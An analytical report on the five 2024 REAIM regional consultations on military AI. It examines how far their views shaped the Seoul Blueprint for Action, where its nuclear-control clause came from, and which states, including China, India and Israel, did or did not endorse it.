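# The REAIM regional consultations and the 2024 Seoul Blueprint for Action on military AI

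## The five regional consultations of 2024 and what each region said

Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of international summits on how armed forces develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul on 9–10 September 2024, 61 states endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text of 20 paragraphs. In the months before Seoul, the two governments and several partners convened five regional consultations, where officials from neighbouring countries compared views on military AI. The convenors wanted these meetings to inform the summit, but it is harder to tell how much of what states said there reached the Blueprint.

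Governments have long held talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. REAIM also covers data analysis, surveillance and software that helps commanders decide. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore writes in *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that the summits were held to widen the debate in this way. In a June 2023 letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2023), the Dutch foreign and defence ministers also wrote that REAIM was broader than the UN talks, and that it was not an alternative forum for formal decisions on autonomous weapons. Their eventual goal was international agreement on norms for military AI, based on existing law.

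About 2,000 people and 80 government delegations attended the summit in The Hague, which produced the Call to Action. The text published by REAIM (2023) has 25 points. Its endorsers say they will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when militaries use AI. They warn that a state that adopts AI late may fall behind militarily, and that one that adopts it without enough testing may cause unintended harm. They invite states to write national strategies, train people and exchange lessons, and they say that developing countries in particular need this exchange. The text bans nothing and sets no deadlines, and Harjani fairly calls it very broad.

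Counts of the endorsing states vary, but the best single figure is 57, which Singapore's defence minister, Ng (2024), later gave in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*. It fits the "more than 50" that the Dutch foreign ministry was using by April, and it rounds to the 60 reported in Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). Courthouse News reported that twenty attending nations had not signed, which also gives 60, since 80 delegations were present. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), spoke of more than 60 countries on the closing day, in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, but this was probably a provisional tally. The United States and China were both among the endorsers.

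### Why the hosts went to the regions

Dutch officials were planning regional meetings within weeks of the first summit. An internal memo of April 2023, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), describes them as workshops to build capacity, raise awareness and involve each region in the political follow-up. In their June letter, the ministers added that they wanted to keep working with the countries that had not yet felt able to join the Call to Action, and that they expected the consultations to help shape the agenda of the Seoul summit.

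The ministers did not promise that the regional meetings would draft or negotiate anything. In the same letter to the Tweede Kamer, they described a larger role for earlier consultations, writing that the Call to Action came out of talks with a group of countries from all regions over the preceding year and a half.

The fullest public account of the 2024 meetings is by Yasmin Afina, in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*. Afina is a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), attended all five consultations, and wrote the report before the Seoul summit took place. South Korea and the Netherlands convened every meeting, with these partners:

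| Region | Date in 2024 | Place | Co-host | Local partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 27 February | Singapore | Singapore | RSIS |
| South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia | 23 May | Istanbul | Türkiye | National Defence University of Türkiye |
| Europe and North America | 30 May | Online | – | – |
| Africa | 6 June | Nairobi | Kenya | Kenya Defence Forces, National Defence University–Kenya |
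| Latin America and the Caribbean | 14 June | Santiago | Chile, Costa Rica | Law Faculty, University of Chile |

The four in-person meetings began with a one-day forecasting exercise run by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. The invited participants and some observers worked through specific situations and possible responses. One situation concerned a state that buys AI from abroad for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Others dealt with military decisions made under high tension and with little time, and with police software trained on public databases and synthetic data. Foreign purchases came up again in several of the consultations. Participants may have been worried about them, or may have raised them partly because they had just spent a day on such cases.

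In the consultations proper, states presented their national views within a frame of six questions:

- What are the region's main difficulties in using military AI responsibly?
- What helps or hinders cooperation, in the region and beyond it?
- How does the region see international humanitarian law, the law on how parties fight armed conflicts and protect civilians, in relation to military AI, and what makes that law hard to apply?
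- How are states putting responsible AI into practice, and what can others learn from them?
- What should international discussions deal with first?
- What should come next in governing military AI?

None of these put draft wording in front of the participants. The last two came nearest to the business of a summit document.

### Who was in the room, and who wrote it down

Afina's report is limited evidence of what governments said. It is one attendee's synthesis, though several colleagues and outside experts reviewed it. She arranges the discussion by theme and mostly attributes views to "some states" or "a number of states", so readers cannot tell how many governments held a position. She lists the organisations that sent experts, such as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, but not the states that took part. Both convening governments help fund UNIDIR's security and technology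 programme, as do six other governments and Microsoft. Afina reports disagreement under five headings but repeats several times that the differences need not harm international alignment, a point that a less sympathetic observer might have made less warmly.

Before the third summit, Afina (2026) wrote in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that South Korea had "crystallized" the regional perspectives in the Blueprint. She was well placed to know, but South Korea helped fund the study. Testing her claim of influence requires comparing the Blueprint with the earlier findings.

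According to *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024), a notice from the co-organiser RSIS, defence and foreign affairs officials from 15 countries, including Singapore, took part in the Asian consultation on 26 and 27 February. Ng said that the countries included China, India and Singapore's fellow members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. China and India both later stayed out of the Blueprint. Neither RSIS nor Ng reports what their officials said at the consultation, and Afina attributes nothing in the discussion to a named government.

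Mwende (2024), in *Nairobi hosts first workshop on responsible use of AI in military*, lists the countries at the Nairobi consultation as Burundi, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa, Senegal, Tanzania and Uganda. With Kenya, that makes thirteen, about a quarter of the continent's states, so the views Afina attributes to "states in Africa" may not represent the whole continent.

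### What was distinctive in each region

States in every region supported some broad aims, including respect for international law and help for countries with fewer resources. The differences between regions are more useful for tracing how the consultations influenced the Blueprint, since a drafter could have written the common points without them.

**Asia.** Maritime security was central at the Singapore consultation. States wanted AI to help them watch and defend their sea borders. They were interested in equipment that can act with some autonomy because communication links often fail far from shore. They also insisted on proper acceptance tests for off-the-shelf systems from foreign suppliers, since a product that works elsewhere may behave differently in local conditions. Many thought the effect of AI on international maritime law needed more study.

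Participants ranked the risks differently. Some put misuse and the spread of AI to "malicious" actors first, while others stressed humanitarian harm or threats to nuclear and regional stability. Some argued that states should ban certain uses, such as highly destructive ones, because of their humanitarian impact, but could allow those meant only to "neutralize" an adversary. Others opposed blanket bans and preferred to judge case by case.

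For the **Istanbul group**, the typical military problem was fighting non-state armed groups on land, in cluttered and inaccessible terrain. Participants discussed the drones, some with autonomous functions, that Türkiye, Iran and China supply across the region. They also pressed the question of corporate accountability. If an AI system malfunctions and kills civilians, existing law offers ways to pursue the commander and the state. It is much less clear what the company that built the system owes anyone, particularly when the company is in another country and nobody can reconstruct why the system acted as it did. Afina notes that other regions have the same problem with foreign suppliers.

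These states generally wanted some kind of formal rules, such as a treaty or a code of conduct. They looked to NATO's AI strategy as a model for shared principles, although most of the region has no military alliance to uphold such a document.

**Africa.** In Nairobi, states treated attention to local context as a precondition for any rules, citing the continent's many internal conflicts, language barriers, ethnic tensions and competition over resources. They generally gave priority to a regional instrument, perhaps even over an international one. They reasoned that international rules should stay general, regional rules can be more specific, and national strategies the most specific. Many governments were waiting for the African Union's Continental AI Strategy before finishing their own. The union adopted it on 17 June, eleven days after the meeting.

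African participants also hoped that local AI development would reduce their dependence on Western technology. They disagreed about AI in nuclear command systems, which some ranked among the top risks and others thought had little to do with Africa.

**Latin America and the Caribbean.** The organisers widened the Santiago meeting beyond the military to include law enforcement, border security and the fight against transnational crime. The region has few conflicts between states, and most of its governments regard organised crime as the main threat. Costa Rica, one of the co-hosts, has no army. Discussion therefore leaned towards international human rights law, which protects individuals against states in both peace and war, and covers policing.

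This is also the only region where Afina names governments. She says Brazil, Chile and Mexico concentrated on legal requirements and technical solutions, while Costa Rica was in a group that cared more about the political process and new norms. Another group wanted regulation but feared that prohibitions would limit its ability to respond to armed groups that use AI. A complaint from the Caribbean appears nowhere else in her report. Small states there consent to help from larger powers in fighting crime, but the larger powers often bring AI with them, and the small states cannot see how it works or hold anyone to account for its use.

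**Europe and North America.** The online meeting had no forecasting exercise, and Afina gives it the least space. She reports that some states favoured binding law, inspired by the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier systems. States at the other end of the debate worried about overregulation and lost innovation. They objected to a treaty and to any document that might lead to one, so even a non-binding summit text could be difficult for them if it pointed too clearly towards binding rules.

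### Armed groups: one worry, three approaches

Non-state armed groups came up in every consultation, and Afina uses them to show how differently regions can handle a shared concern. For example, an insurgent group might acquire drones with AI functions, and a government might use AI to fight back.

African states would tend to begin with the rights of the people affected. International humanitarian law applies once there is an armed conflict, but human rights law also covers police and counter-terrorism operations in peacetime and, according to Afina, generally gives individuals more protection. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights adds a right to national and international peace and security, which she traces to post-colonial experience. States would then consider trade and economic and social rights.

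The Istanbul group saw enforcement against the insurgents as the difficulty. If the fighting is intense enough to count as a non-international armed conflict, humanitarian law clearly binds them, but someone must still reach the area, collect evidence and find governments willing to act. Below that threshold, human rights law and national law apply, and cyber operations in particular often fall into a "grey zone" between peace and active conflict. States in this group wanted research on accountability in such cases and on ways to compensate civilian victims.

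Many Latin American and Caribbean governments would see the same group as closer to a criminal organisation, and the response as law enforcement. The response would then be judged against the right to life, which forbids "arbitrary" killing. Afina cites a 2019 comment by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a major human rights treaty. The committee said that states should consider the right to life from the time they study or buy a weapon, and should not develop autonomous weapons unless their use would respect that right.

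A general warning about armed groups and AI could therefore have come from any of the five meetings. Wording on the liability of these groups would suggest Istanbul as the source, while wording on policing and the right to life would suggest Santiago or perhaps Nairobi.

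## The Blueprint's text compared with the findings of the consultations

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has a short preamble and 20 paragraphs in three parts. The preamble invites "all stakeholders", companies and universities as well as states, to take up a series of positions. Most paragraphs begin with a verb such as "affirm", "recognize" or "stress", and only three begin with "commit": to discuss measures for responsible AI (paragraph 10), to cooperate more on capacity-building (training and exchange that help states with fewer resources, paragraph 16), and to continue the dialogue (paragraph 20).

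Paragraphs 1–6 concern peace and security, which endorsers agree military AI should not undermine. They list benefits such as better situational awareness, more precise attacks, support for peacekeeping and easier verification of arms control. The risks include design flaws, biased data, misuse, an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. Paragraph 4 identifies five uses for particular attention: weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Paragraph 5 deals with weapons of mass destruction and human control over nuclear weapons, and paragraph 6 with keeping harmful capabilities from "irresponsible actors".

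Paragraphs 7–12 turn to implementation. States should follow international law and write national strategies, policies and legislation "as appropriate". Paragraph 9 holds six principles:

- AI applications should be ethical and human-centric.
- Their use must comply with national and international law.
- Humans remain responsible, and can never transfer responsibility to machines.
- Safeguards should reduce the risk of malfunctions and unintended consequences.
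- Humans should stay appropriately involved, including through judgement and control over the use of force.
- Personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what a system produces.

Endorsers then promise more discussion of testing, oversight and training. They encourage legal reviews, in which a state checks whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, and add that none of this should hamper innovation.

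Paragraphs 13–20, on future governance, are mostly about how states should talk to each other. They cover inclusiveness, help for developing countries, data, flexibility and REAIM's relation to other forums.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters at the time that the talks were moving "more towards action", including by laying out what kind of risk assessments states should make. The Blueprint calls for states to assess risks and encourages measures to reduce them, but it does not specify what kind of assessment states should make.

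### Where the points of agreement appear

Afina found six points on which states in most or all regions agreed. She also reported that states wanted more work on data governance and a clearer division of labour between forums. The table shows where each theme appears in the Blueprint and whether it was already in the 2023 Call to Action or the Political Declaration of the same year, a US-led, non-binding statement on military AI and autonomy. A post by Steene and Jenks (2023), *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, gives the final text of November 2023 with commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had worked on the Declaration.

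| Theme in the consultations | Blueprint paragraphs | Forerunners in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 2 | Call to Action 2; Political Declaration B |
| International law and ethics | 7, 9a–b | Law in both, ethics in the Declaration; human rights law in neither |
| The human element | 9c, 9e, 9f | Call to Action 6, 12 and 13; Declaration G |
| Engagement with industry and civil society | 11 | Call to Action 9, 14 and 16 |
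| Regional dialogue | 14, 20 | Call to Action 17, but only for "global dialogue" |
| Capacity-building | 15–16 | Call to Action 15 and 18 |
| Data governance | 17 | Call to Action 10, in firmer terms |
| Complementary forums | 19 | The Declaration's closing commitment, in part |

All eight themes are in the Blueprint, though mostly in terms general enough to cover states that disagreed about the details. On the human element, for example, Afina reports that certain states thought a human in the loop was sometimes neither feasible nor desirable, such as in automated cyber defence. Those states can accept the Blueprint's "appropriate" human involvement, as can states that want tight control over every attack. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which hosted the next summit, later credited the Blueprint with "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates on autonomous weapons but absent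 from the Blueprint.

States at the consultations also disagreed about industry's role. Some held that only states may set norms, with companies and civil society helping to carry them out, while others wanted outside experts included in formal deliberations. The 2023 Call to Action invited all stakeholders to "join" it. The Blueprint invites states to join and everyone else to "support and associate with" it. This wording is closer to the first view, although the drafters may simply have wanted a clear list of governments.

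On capacity-building, the Blueprint goes slightly beyond the Call to Action. The Call to Action aimed for developing countries to benefit from exchange, and paragraph 15 of the Blueprint adds the aim of their "full participation" in discussions on governance. But states at the consultations had asked for more practical measures, including regular, formal channels for sharing information, and Afina recommended standardised training, perhaps with certificates. The Blueprint does not set up a programme or promise funding.

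The Blueprint's paragraph on data is weaker than the one in the Call to Action. In the Call to Action, as published by REAIM, endorsers affirmed that militaries should collect, use, share and delete data in line with international law, and have adequate data protection and quality controls from the early design phase. In the Blueprint, they acknowledge only a need for "further discussions on adequate data governance mechanisms". Afina had listed data governance among the subjects that states had explored too little. The drafters may have weakened the text in response to the consultations, or because governments disagreed over the wording.

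Paragraph 19 only partly meets the request about forums. Endorsers say that the various initiatives should be "synergistic and complementary", but not which forum should do what. They name the Political Declaration and several UN bodies but not the Freetown and Belén communiqués, in which West African, Latin American and Caribbean governments had called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Both communiqués were on Afina's list of parallel efforts, but the paragraph covers them only under the general phrase "relevant regional and international conferences".

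### What the drafters narrowed or left out

The Blueprint barely addresses non-state armed groups, which were a worry in every region. Paragraph 5 refers to "non-state actors including terrorist groups", but only in connection with the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Paragraph 6 refers to "irresponsible actors", which could include an armed group, a company or a state. Neither paragraph deals with insurgents with cheap drones, the ordinary case that worried participants. The Blueprint also does not cover the liability of such groups, the difficulty of collecting evidence in places they control, or compensation for their victims.

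Paragraph 6 also narrows a demand for fair access. According to Afina, states wanted to keep AI from people who would misuse it, but feared that controls would disadvantage poorer states, which stand to gain most from cheap and open systems. She was explicitly discussing access for security and defence. In the Blueprint, endorsers say that controls should leave fair access to AI intact, but only in "other non-military domains". This wording gives no assurance to a government that wants to use AI to monitor its coast or defend its networks.

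Several other subjects are missing altogether:

- **Policing and organised crime.** Human rights law is in paragraph 7, but the text is confined to the military domain and does not mention the right to life. Nor does it address the overlap between armies and police, which had led the organisers to widen the Santiago meeting.
- **Corporate liability.** Humans remain responsible under paragraph 9c, but the text does not say whether this could include the developers of a faulty system or the company that sold it.
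- **Interoperability.** Participants in Istanbul asked whether AI systems would work with those of allies and with older equipment. The Blueprint has nothing on this.
- **Foreign purchases.** Paragraph 10 mentions "rigorous testing and evaluation", which could cover acceptance tests, but there is nothing on procurement or on what a buyer may demand from a foreign supplier.

One explanation is that the drafters wanted a short text that most states could accept, and these subjects are either contentious or specific to some regions. The successor document, *Pathways to Action*, which REAIM (2026) produced for the third summit in Spain, covers some of them. It has recommendations on testing requirements in procurement, a separate section on industry and a reference to "accountability gaps". However, it still places responsibility with "States and individuals" and omits corporate liability and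 policing.

### The open question of binding rules

States at the consultations disagreed most about what the talks on military AI should lead to. Some wanted a new treaty on military AI. Others wanted to settle the issue of autonomous weapons first, either within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons or in a forum with wider membership, and others thought existing law was enough. They also disagreed about whether holding talks outside the UN helped or harmed it.

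Three paragraphs allow each side to endorse the Blueprint without giving up its position. In paragraph 10, endorsers commit to discuss measures "including through international normative frameworks". Such a framework could be a treaty, a code of conduct or the Political Declaration, and endorsers commit only to discussion. Paragraph 12 states that work on responsible AI can go on "in parallel" with research and innovation without hampering them, which reassures states worried about overregulation. Paragraph 18 calls for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" that keeps pace with the technology. Opponents of a treaty can cite this because treaties are slow to negotiate and hard to amend, but supporters can answer that a treaty may be flexible too.

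The Blueprint explicitly mentions new legislation only in paragraph 8, which refers to national strategies and laws. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that neither the Call to Action nor the Blueprint contains binding rules or calls for new legal safeguards. This is accurate. The Blueprint does not rule out a treaty, but it gives governments that want one no commitment they could later hold the others to.

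### Did South Korea carry the regional views into the text?

Afina's 2026 statement that South Korea "crystallized" the regional views in the Blueprint is still the most direct claim that the consultations influenced the text. Her examples are principles in the document that call for compliance with international law, other legal frameworks, "regional instruments" and ethics, and for safeguards against malfunction or unintended consequences. She does not explain how the drafters used what they had heard.

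These are poor examples of regional influence. The Political Declaration already covered law and ethics, and its paragraph J called for "appropriate safeguards" against failures and unintended consequences. The general reference to regional instruments is new, but the Call to Action had already required data practices to be consistent with "national, regional and international legal frameworks".

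Other passages are even closer to the Declaration. Paragraph 2 of the Blueprint states, in nearly the same words as the Declaration's paragraph B, that AI may enhance the implementation of humanitarian law and help protect civilians and civilian objects. Paragraph 19 ends "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora", the same phrase that closes the Declaration's list of commitments. The drafters very probably consulted the Declaration. South Korean officials told Reuters that the Blueprint covered much of the same ground as principles set out elsewhere.

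The consultations could still have mattered for these passages. If states in five meetings repeated their support for a principle from 2023, South Korea could keep it with more confidence. But the Blueprint could have contained the same sentences without any consultations, so the wording does not show whether they mattered.

#### The origin of the nuclear clause

In paragraph 5 of the Blueprint, endorsers call for "human control and involvement" in every step that is "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) traces this wording to a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in 2022 to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Quotations in the Arms Control Association's *“Human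 in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* confirm that the full 19-word formula is identical in the two documents.

The same formula was in the first version of the Political Declaration, which the United States presented at the Hague summit in February 2023. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* quotes it in full. The clause was no longer in the declaration by November. Su and colleagues report that US consultations with allies had suggested that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". The United States still promoted the principle, and in May 2024, during the regional consultations, a US official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment.

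Some states in Asia and Africa ranked nuclear risks high at the consultations, but Afina reports no request for this commitment, and the chance that participants independently arrived at the same 19 words is negligible. The clause came from three nuclear-armed states. The drafters in Seoul added the ending, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This looks like a concession to states that dislike any text implying that nuclear use could be acceptable if a human decides on it. It could have come from comments on a draft as easily as from a regional meeting.

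The clause is also less demanding than it sounds, because it does not define which actions are "critical" or how much involvement is enough. The Arms Control Association notes that there are still no agreed guidelines on how states might use AI tools in nuclear operations. *Pathways to Action* has no nuclear clause.

An RSIS commentary (2025) identifies three points in the Blueprint as potentially important for future norms: human control over nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance. All three have older sources. The nuclear clause dates from 2022, the Political Declaration included legal reviews, and the Call to Action was stronger on data than the Blueprint.

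#### What the two governments said about the drafting

The convenors' own accounts give Afina's claim little support. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stated in *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024) that the first meeting was meant to deepen understanding in the region and encourage open discussion. After the last meeting in June, the South Korean government promised to incorporate the opinions it had gathered into its preparations for the summit. This was the closest it came to a promise about the Blueprint's text, and "preparations" could equally mean the programme or the list of speakers.

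Official accounts given after the Blueprint was finished leave out the regional consultations that preceded it. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, South Korea's foreign minister, Cho (2024), called the Blueprint "our collective answer to the Call to Action" and credited the combined wisdom of governments, academia, industry and civil society, but did not mention the consultations. His ministry's account of the results, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), does not mention them either. *Brief van de Ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), a letter from the Dutch government to parliament, has a heading for the summits and the regional consultations, but the text under it covers only the later consultations of 2025. These omissions are weak evidence, since a closing speech would not normally describe how a text was drafted, but both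 governments had convened the consultations and had a reason to publicize their results.

The ministry's account does suggest that the consultations may have influenced the Blueprint indirectly, through the summit's agenda. The summit's three plenary sessions dealt with the implications of AI for peace and security, its responsible application, and future governance, and the three parts of the Blueprint have nearly the same titles. The Dutch ministers had told the Tweede Kamer that the consultations would help to shape the agenda. If they did, they may also have shaped the Blueprint's outline, though the three headings are broad enough for almost any conference on military AI.

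#### Sorting the paragraphs

A paragraph of the Blueprint is more likely to reflect regional influence if its content appears in Afina's findings but in neither of the 2023 texts. This test divides the Blueprint roughly as follows.

| Product of the consultations? | Paragraphs |
|---|---|
| Likely | 14, 20; the references to regional instruments in 7 and regional events in 19 |
| Possible | 3, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15, 18; human rights law in 7; complementary forums in 19 |
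| Unlikely | 1, 2, 5, 8, 9, 11, 13, 16, 17 |

Paragraph 14 is the part of the Blueprint that most plausibly reflects the consultations. The 2023 Call to Action observed that the use of military AI "differs per state". The Blueprint recognises that states and regions are at different stages, come from different security environments and have different concerns, which is close to a summary of Afina's chapter on disagreements. In paragraph 20, the "global dialogue" of 2023 has become "global and regional dialogue". The word "regional" appears once in the Call to Action and nine times in the Blueprint, though some of that increase may owe more to the hosts' wish to record that the meetings took place than to anything states said at them.

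The reference to human rights law is a more substantial addition. African and Latin American states had particularly emphasized this law, and neither 2023 document mentions it. But UN texts often list the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law together, as paragraph 7 does, so the drafters may have copied a standard formula. The phrase "as applicable" also lets states dispute when human rights law governs military operations.

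Paragraphs 3 and 4 match Afina's lists of risks and uses fairly well, though any defence ministry could have produced the same lists. Her report includes the risks of miscalculation and a lower barrier to the use of force, and uses in decision support, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Paragraph 12 addresses a concern about innovation that some European or North American states raised, but the United States had already presented the Political Declaration as preserving states' ability to develop military AI. Paragraph 11 includes confidence-building measures, which appear in Afina's report but in neither earlier text, although the rest of the paragraph contains ideas already present in 2023.

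The origin of paragraph 6 is the hardest to determine. The paragraph pairs controls on dangerous capabilities with a guarantee of fair access, as Afina's account does, and nothing like it appears in the Call to Action or the Political Declaration, which suggests that it came from the consultations. But states have argued for decades over the same issue in nuclear technology, and the South Korean official who opened the Singapore consultation was his ministry's director-general for nonproliferation and nuclear affairs. His department would have known the argument well before any state raised it there.

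## Which states endorsed the Blueprint and which did not

If the consultations led states to see the Blueprint as partly their own, the states that took part should have been more willing to endorse it. This can be checked only roughly, because the South Korean government's account of the results gives the total number of endorsing states but does not name them.

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 endorsing states at the closing session on 10 September 2024. The number that attended without endorsing depends on how attendance is counted. The ministry reported more than 90 states at that day's ministerial roundtable. Daum's Korea Herald story, *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), gives 96 countries, but that figure covers the origins of all 1,952 participants, including some who worked for companies or universities. Lee's Reuters report,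 *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, counts roughly 30 nations that sent a government representative but did not endorse the document. The number is therefore probably between 30 and 35.

These states did not abstain in the strict sense, because there was no vote. The Blueprint ends by inviting states to join, and the South Korean foreign minister closed the summit "with the endorsement of the Blueprint for Action". A government that had not endorsed it by then may have objected to the text or may have been waiting for approval from its capital. Late endorsements after the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, suggest that such delays are common. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports 35 endorsers at the close. Three weeks later there were 40, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the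 REAIM Summit* (2026), and the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now has 45 names. The Blueprint may also have gained a few late endorsers, although RSIS still gave the total as "more than 60" in 2026.

### The regional pattern

Only some of the 61 endorsing states are named in accounts of the summit. The Korea Herald story lists nine, provided by South Korea's foreign ministry: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine, Japan, Pakistan and South Korea itself. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) adds Canada, and RSIS adds Brunei, the Philippines and Singapore. These 13 states, chosen mostly for their prominence, are too few for a regional breakdown.

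Full lists of endorsers are available for the summits before and after Seoul. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists 57 endorsers of the Call to Action, which confirms the figure Singapore's defence minister gave. The table sorts both lists roughly by consultation region. It groups all of Europe with Türkiye and the South Caucasus because the record does not show which south-eastern European states belonged to the Istanbul group.

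| Region | Call to Action, 2023 | A Coruña document, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, North America, Türkiye, South Caucasus | 37 (65%) | 32 (71%) |
| Middle East | 6 (11%) | 0 |
| Asia and Australia | 7 (12%) | 6 (13%) |
| Africa | 4 (7%) | 4 (9%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 (5%) | 3 (7%) |

Unless 2024 was very unusual, most of the Blueprint's endorsers were also European or North American. That region had only an online consultation.

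Southeast Asia is the only region with exact figures for 2024. By January 2025, three of the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, Brunei, the Philippines and Singapore, had endorsed the Blueprint. Only Singapore and Malaysia had endorsed the earlier Call to Action, and Malaysia did not endorse the Blueprint. If all ten members sent officials to the Singapore consultation, which China and India also attended, at least nine of the 15 countries represented there did not later endorse the Blueprint. The meeting evidently did not persuade most participants to sign, though their views may still have influenced the text.

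The evidence for an effect is slightly better in Africa. All four African endorsers in 2026 (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) had attended the Nairobi consultation, and only Morocco had endorsed the earlier Call to Action. But the convenors probably invited governments that were already interested, and these states had another round of consultations in 2025 before they endorsed. Rwanda, by contrast, endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 and attended the Nairobi consultation but is not on the 2026 list.

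The five governments that co-hosted consultations also differ. Chile, Singapore and Türkiye are on both full lists, so their support did not depend on hosting a meeting. Kenya is the only one on the second list but not the first. It also co-hosted the Seoul summit, so its endorsement of the Blueprint was to be expected. Costa Rica is on neither list. Afina placed it among the states most interested in new norms, so it may want a treaty and see little point in another non-binding text, but that is a guess.

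### China

China, which had endorsed the Call to Action, sent a delegation to Seoul and joined the ministerial dialogue, but it did not endorse the Blueprint. The Reuters story in Dawn incorrectly reports that China did not endorse the Call to Action in The Hague either, and Prasad (2024), in *AI in Warfare*, incorrectly lists China among the Blueprint's endorsers.

The day after the summit, reporters asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning for details. She said that China had been invited to send a delegation, which had explained the country's principles of AI governance at the summit. *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), in the state-run Global Times, lists these principles as a prudent and responsible attitude, developing AI for good, a people-centred approach, "agile governance" and multilateralism. Mao said that other parties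 had received the principles well and that China would remain open and constructive. She also referred to the Global Initiative for AI Governance, which President Xi Jinping had proposed in October 2023. Fox News (2024) noted that she did not say why China had not backed the Blueprint.

The delegation's remarks in Seoul do not explain the decision either. Its leader, Ma Shengkun of the ministry's arms control department, warned of miscalculation and an arms race, and encouraged states to assess risks and train personnel, all of which the Blueprint covers. Ma emphasized the duty of major powers to respect other countries' security concerns more than the Blueprint does, but that is hardly a reason to reject it.

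Outside observers have inferred reasons for China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) connects the decision with the clause on human control over nuclear weapons. The timing fits, since the clause was new to the REAIM texts and the United States had publicly urged China to make the same commitment only four months earlier. Endorsing the Blueprint could have looked like giving in to US pressure. But in November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden publicly agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, so China did not object to the principle itself. China also did not endorse the A Coruña document, which has no nuclear clause.

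Military competition is another common explanation. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that some observers suspect China of avoiding any framework that might slow its adoption of military AI, at a time when US export restrictions already limit its access to advanced chips. This explanation is less convincing because the Blueprint is not binding, paragraph 12 protects research and innovation, and the United States endorsed it despite having just as much at stake.

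The foundation also suggests that China prefers UN-led processes to agreements that it sees as dominated by the West. China was promoting its own initiative, and in July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building. The Blueprint refers approvingly to the US-led Political Declaration. Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) points out that China has not endorsed that declaration. When the Call to Action was issued in February 2023, the United States was only just presenting the declaration's first version. Of the three explanations, this one fits China's later behaviour best, but it does not explain why China accepted the Call to Action, which also came from outside the UN.

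In a Carnegie Council article, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, concludes from the 30 or so missing endorsements that states still disagree about what "responsible AI" means and that democracies put more weight on values than authoritarian governments do. She adds that this does not mean a lack of concern. In one session in Seoul, Chinese representatives privately expressed worry about Israel's use of AI in Gaza.

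### India, Israel and Russia

India and Israel attended the summit and did not endorse the Blueprint. Neither had endorsed the Call to Action.

Prasad, a research intern at CENJOWS, a defence think tank in New Delhi, describes India's approach as "wait and watch". This is her phrase, not a government explanation. She thinks the approach is a mistake and that India should help write the rules now rather than seek changes later, as it had to with nuclear agreements.

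India does not seem to object to the Blueprint's principles. In a submission to the UN, it wrote that humanitarian law applies fully to military AI, that human judgement and oversight are essential, and that India is "committed to the responsible AI in the military domain". It also wanted any collective effort to respect national jurisdiction and capacities. NDTV reported that at UN talks in Geneva in June 2026, the Indian ambassador said accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", nearly the same wording as paragraph 9c of the Blueprint. He also called for fair access to AI for developing countries. The Blueprint promises such access only outside the military domain, so this may be a point of disagreement, although India has not publicly linked it to its decision.

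Rosen wrote in September 2024 that Israel had endorsed none of the main texts on military AI, including the Political Declaration launched by the United States, Israel's closest ally, and that it was already using AI-enabled systems in Gaza.

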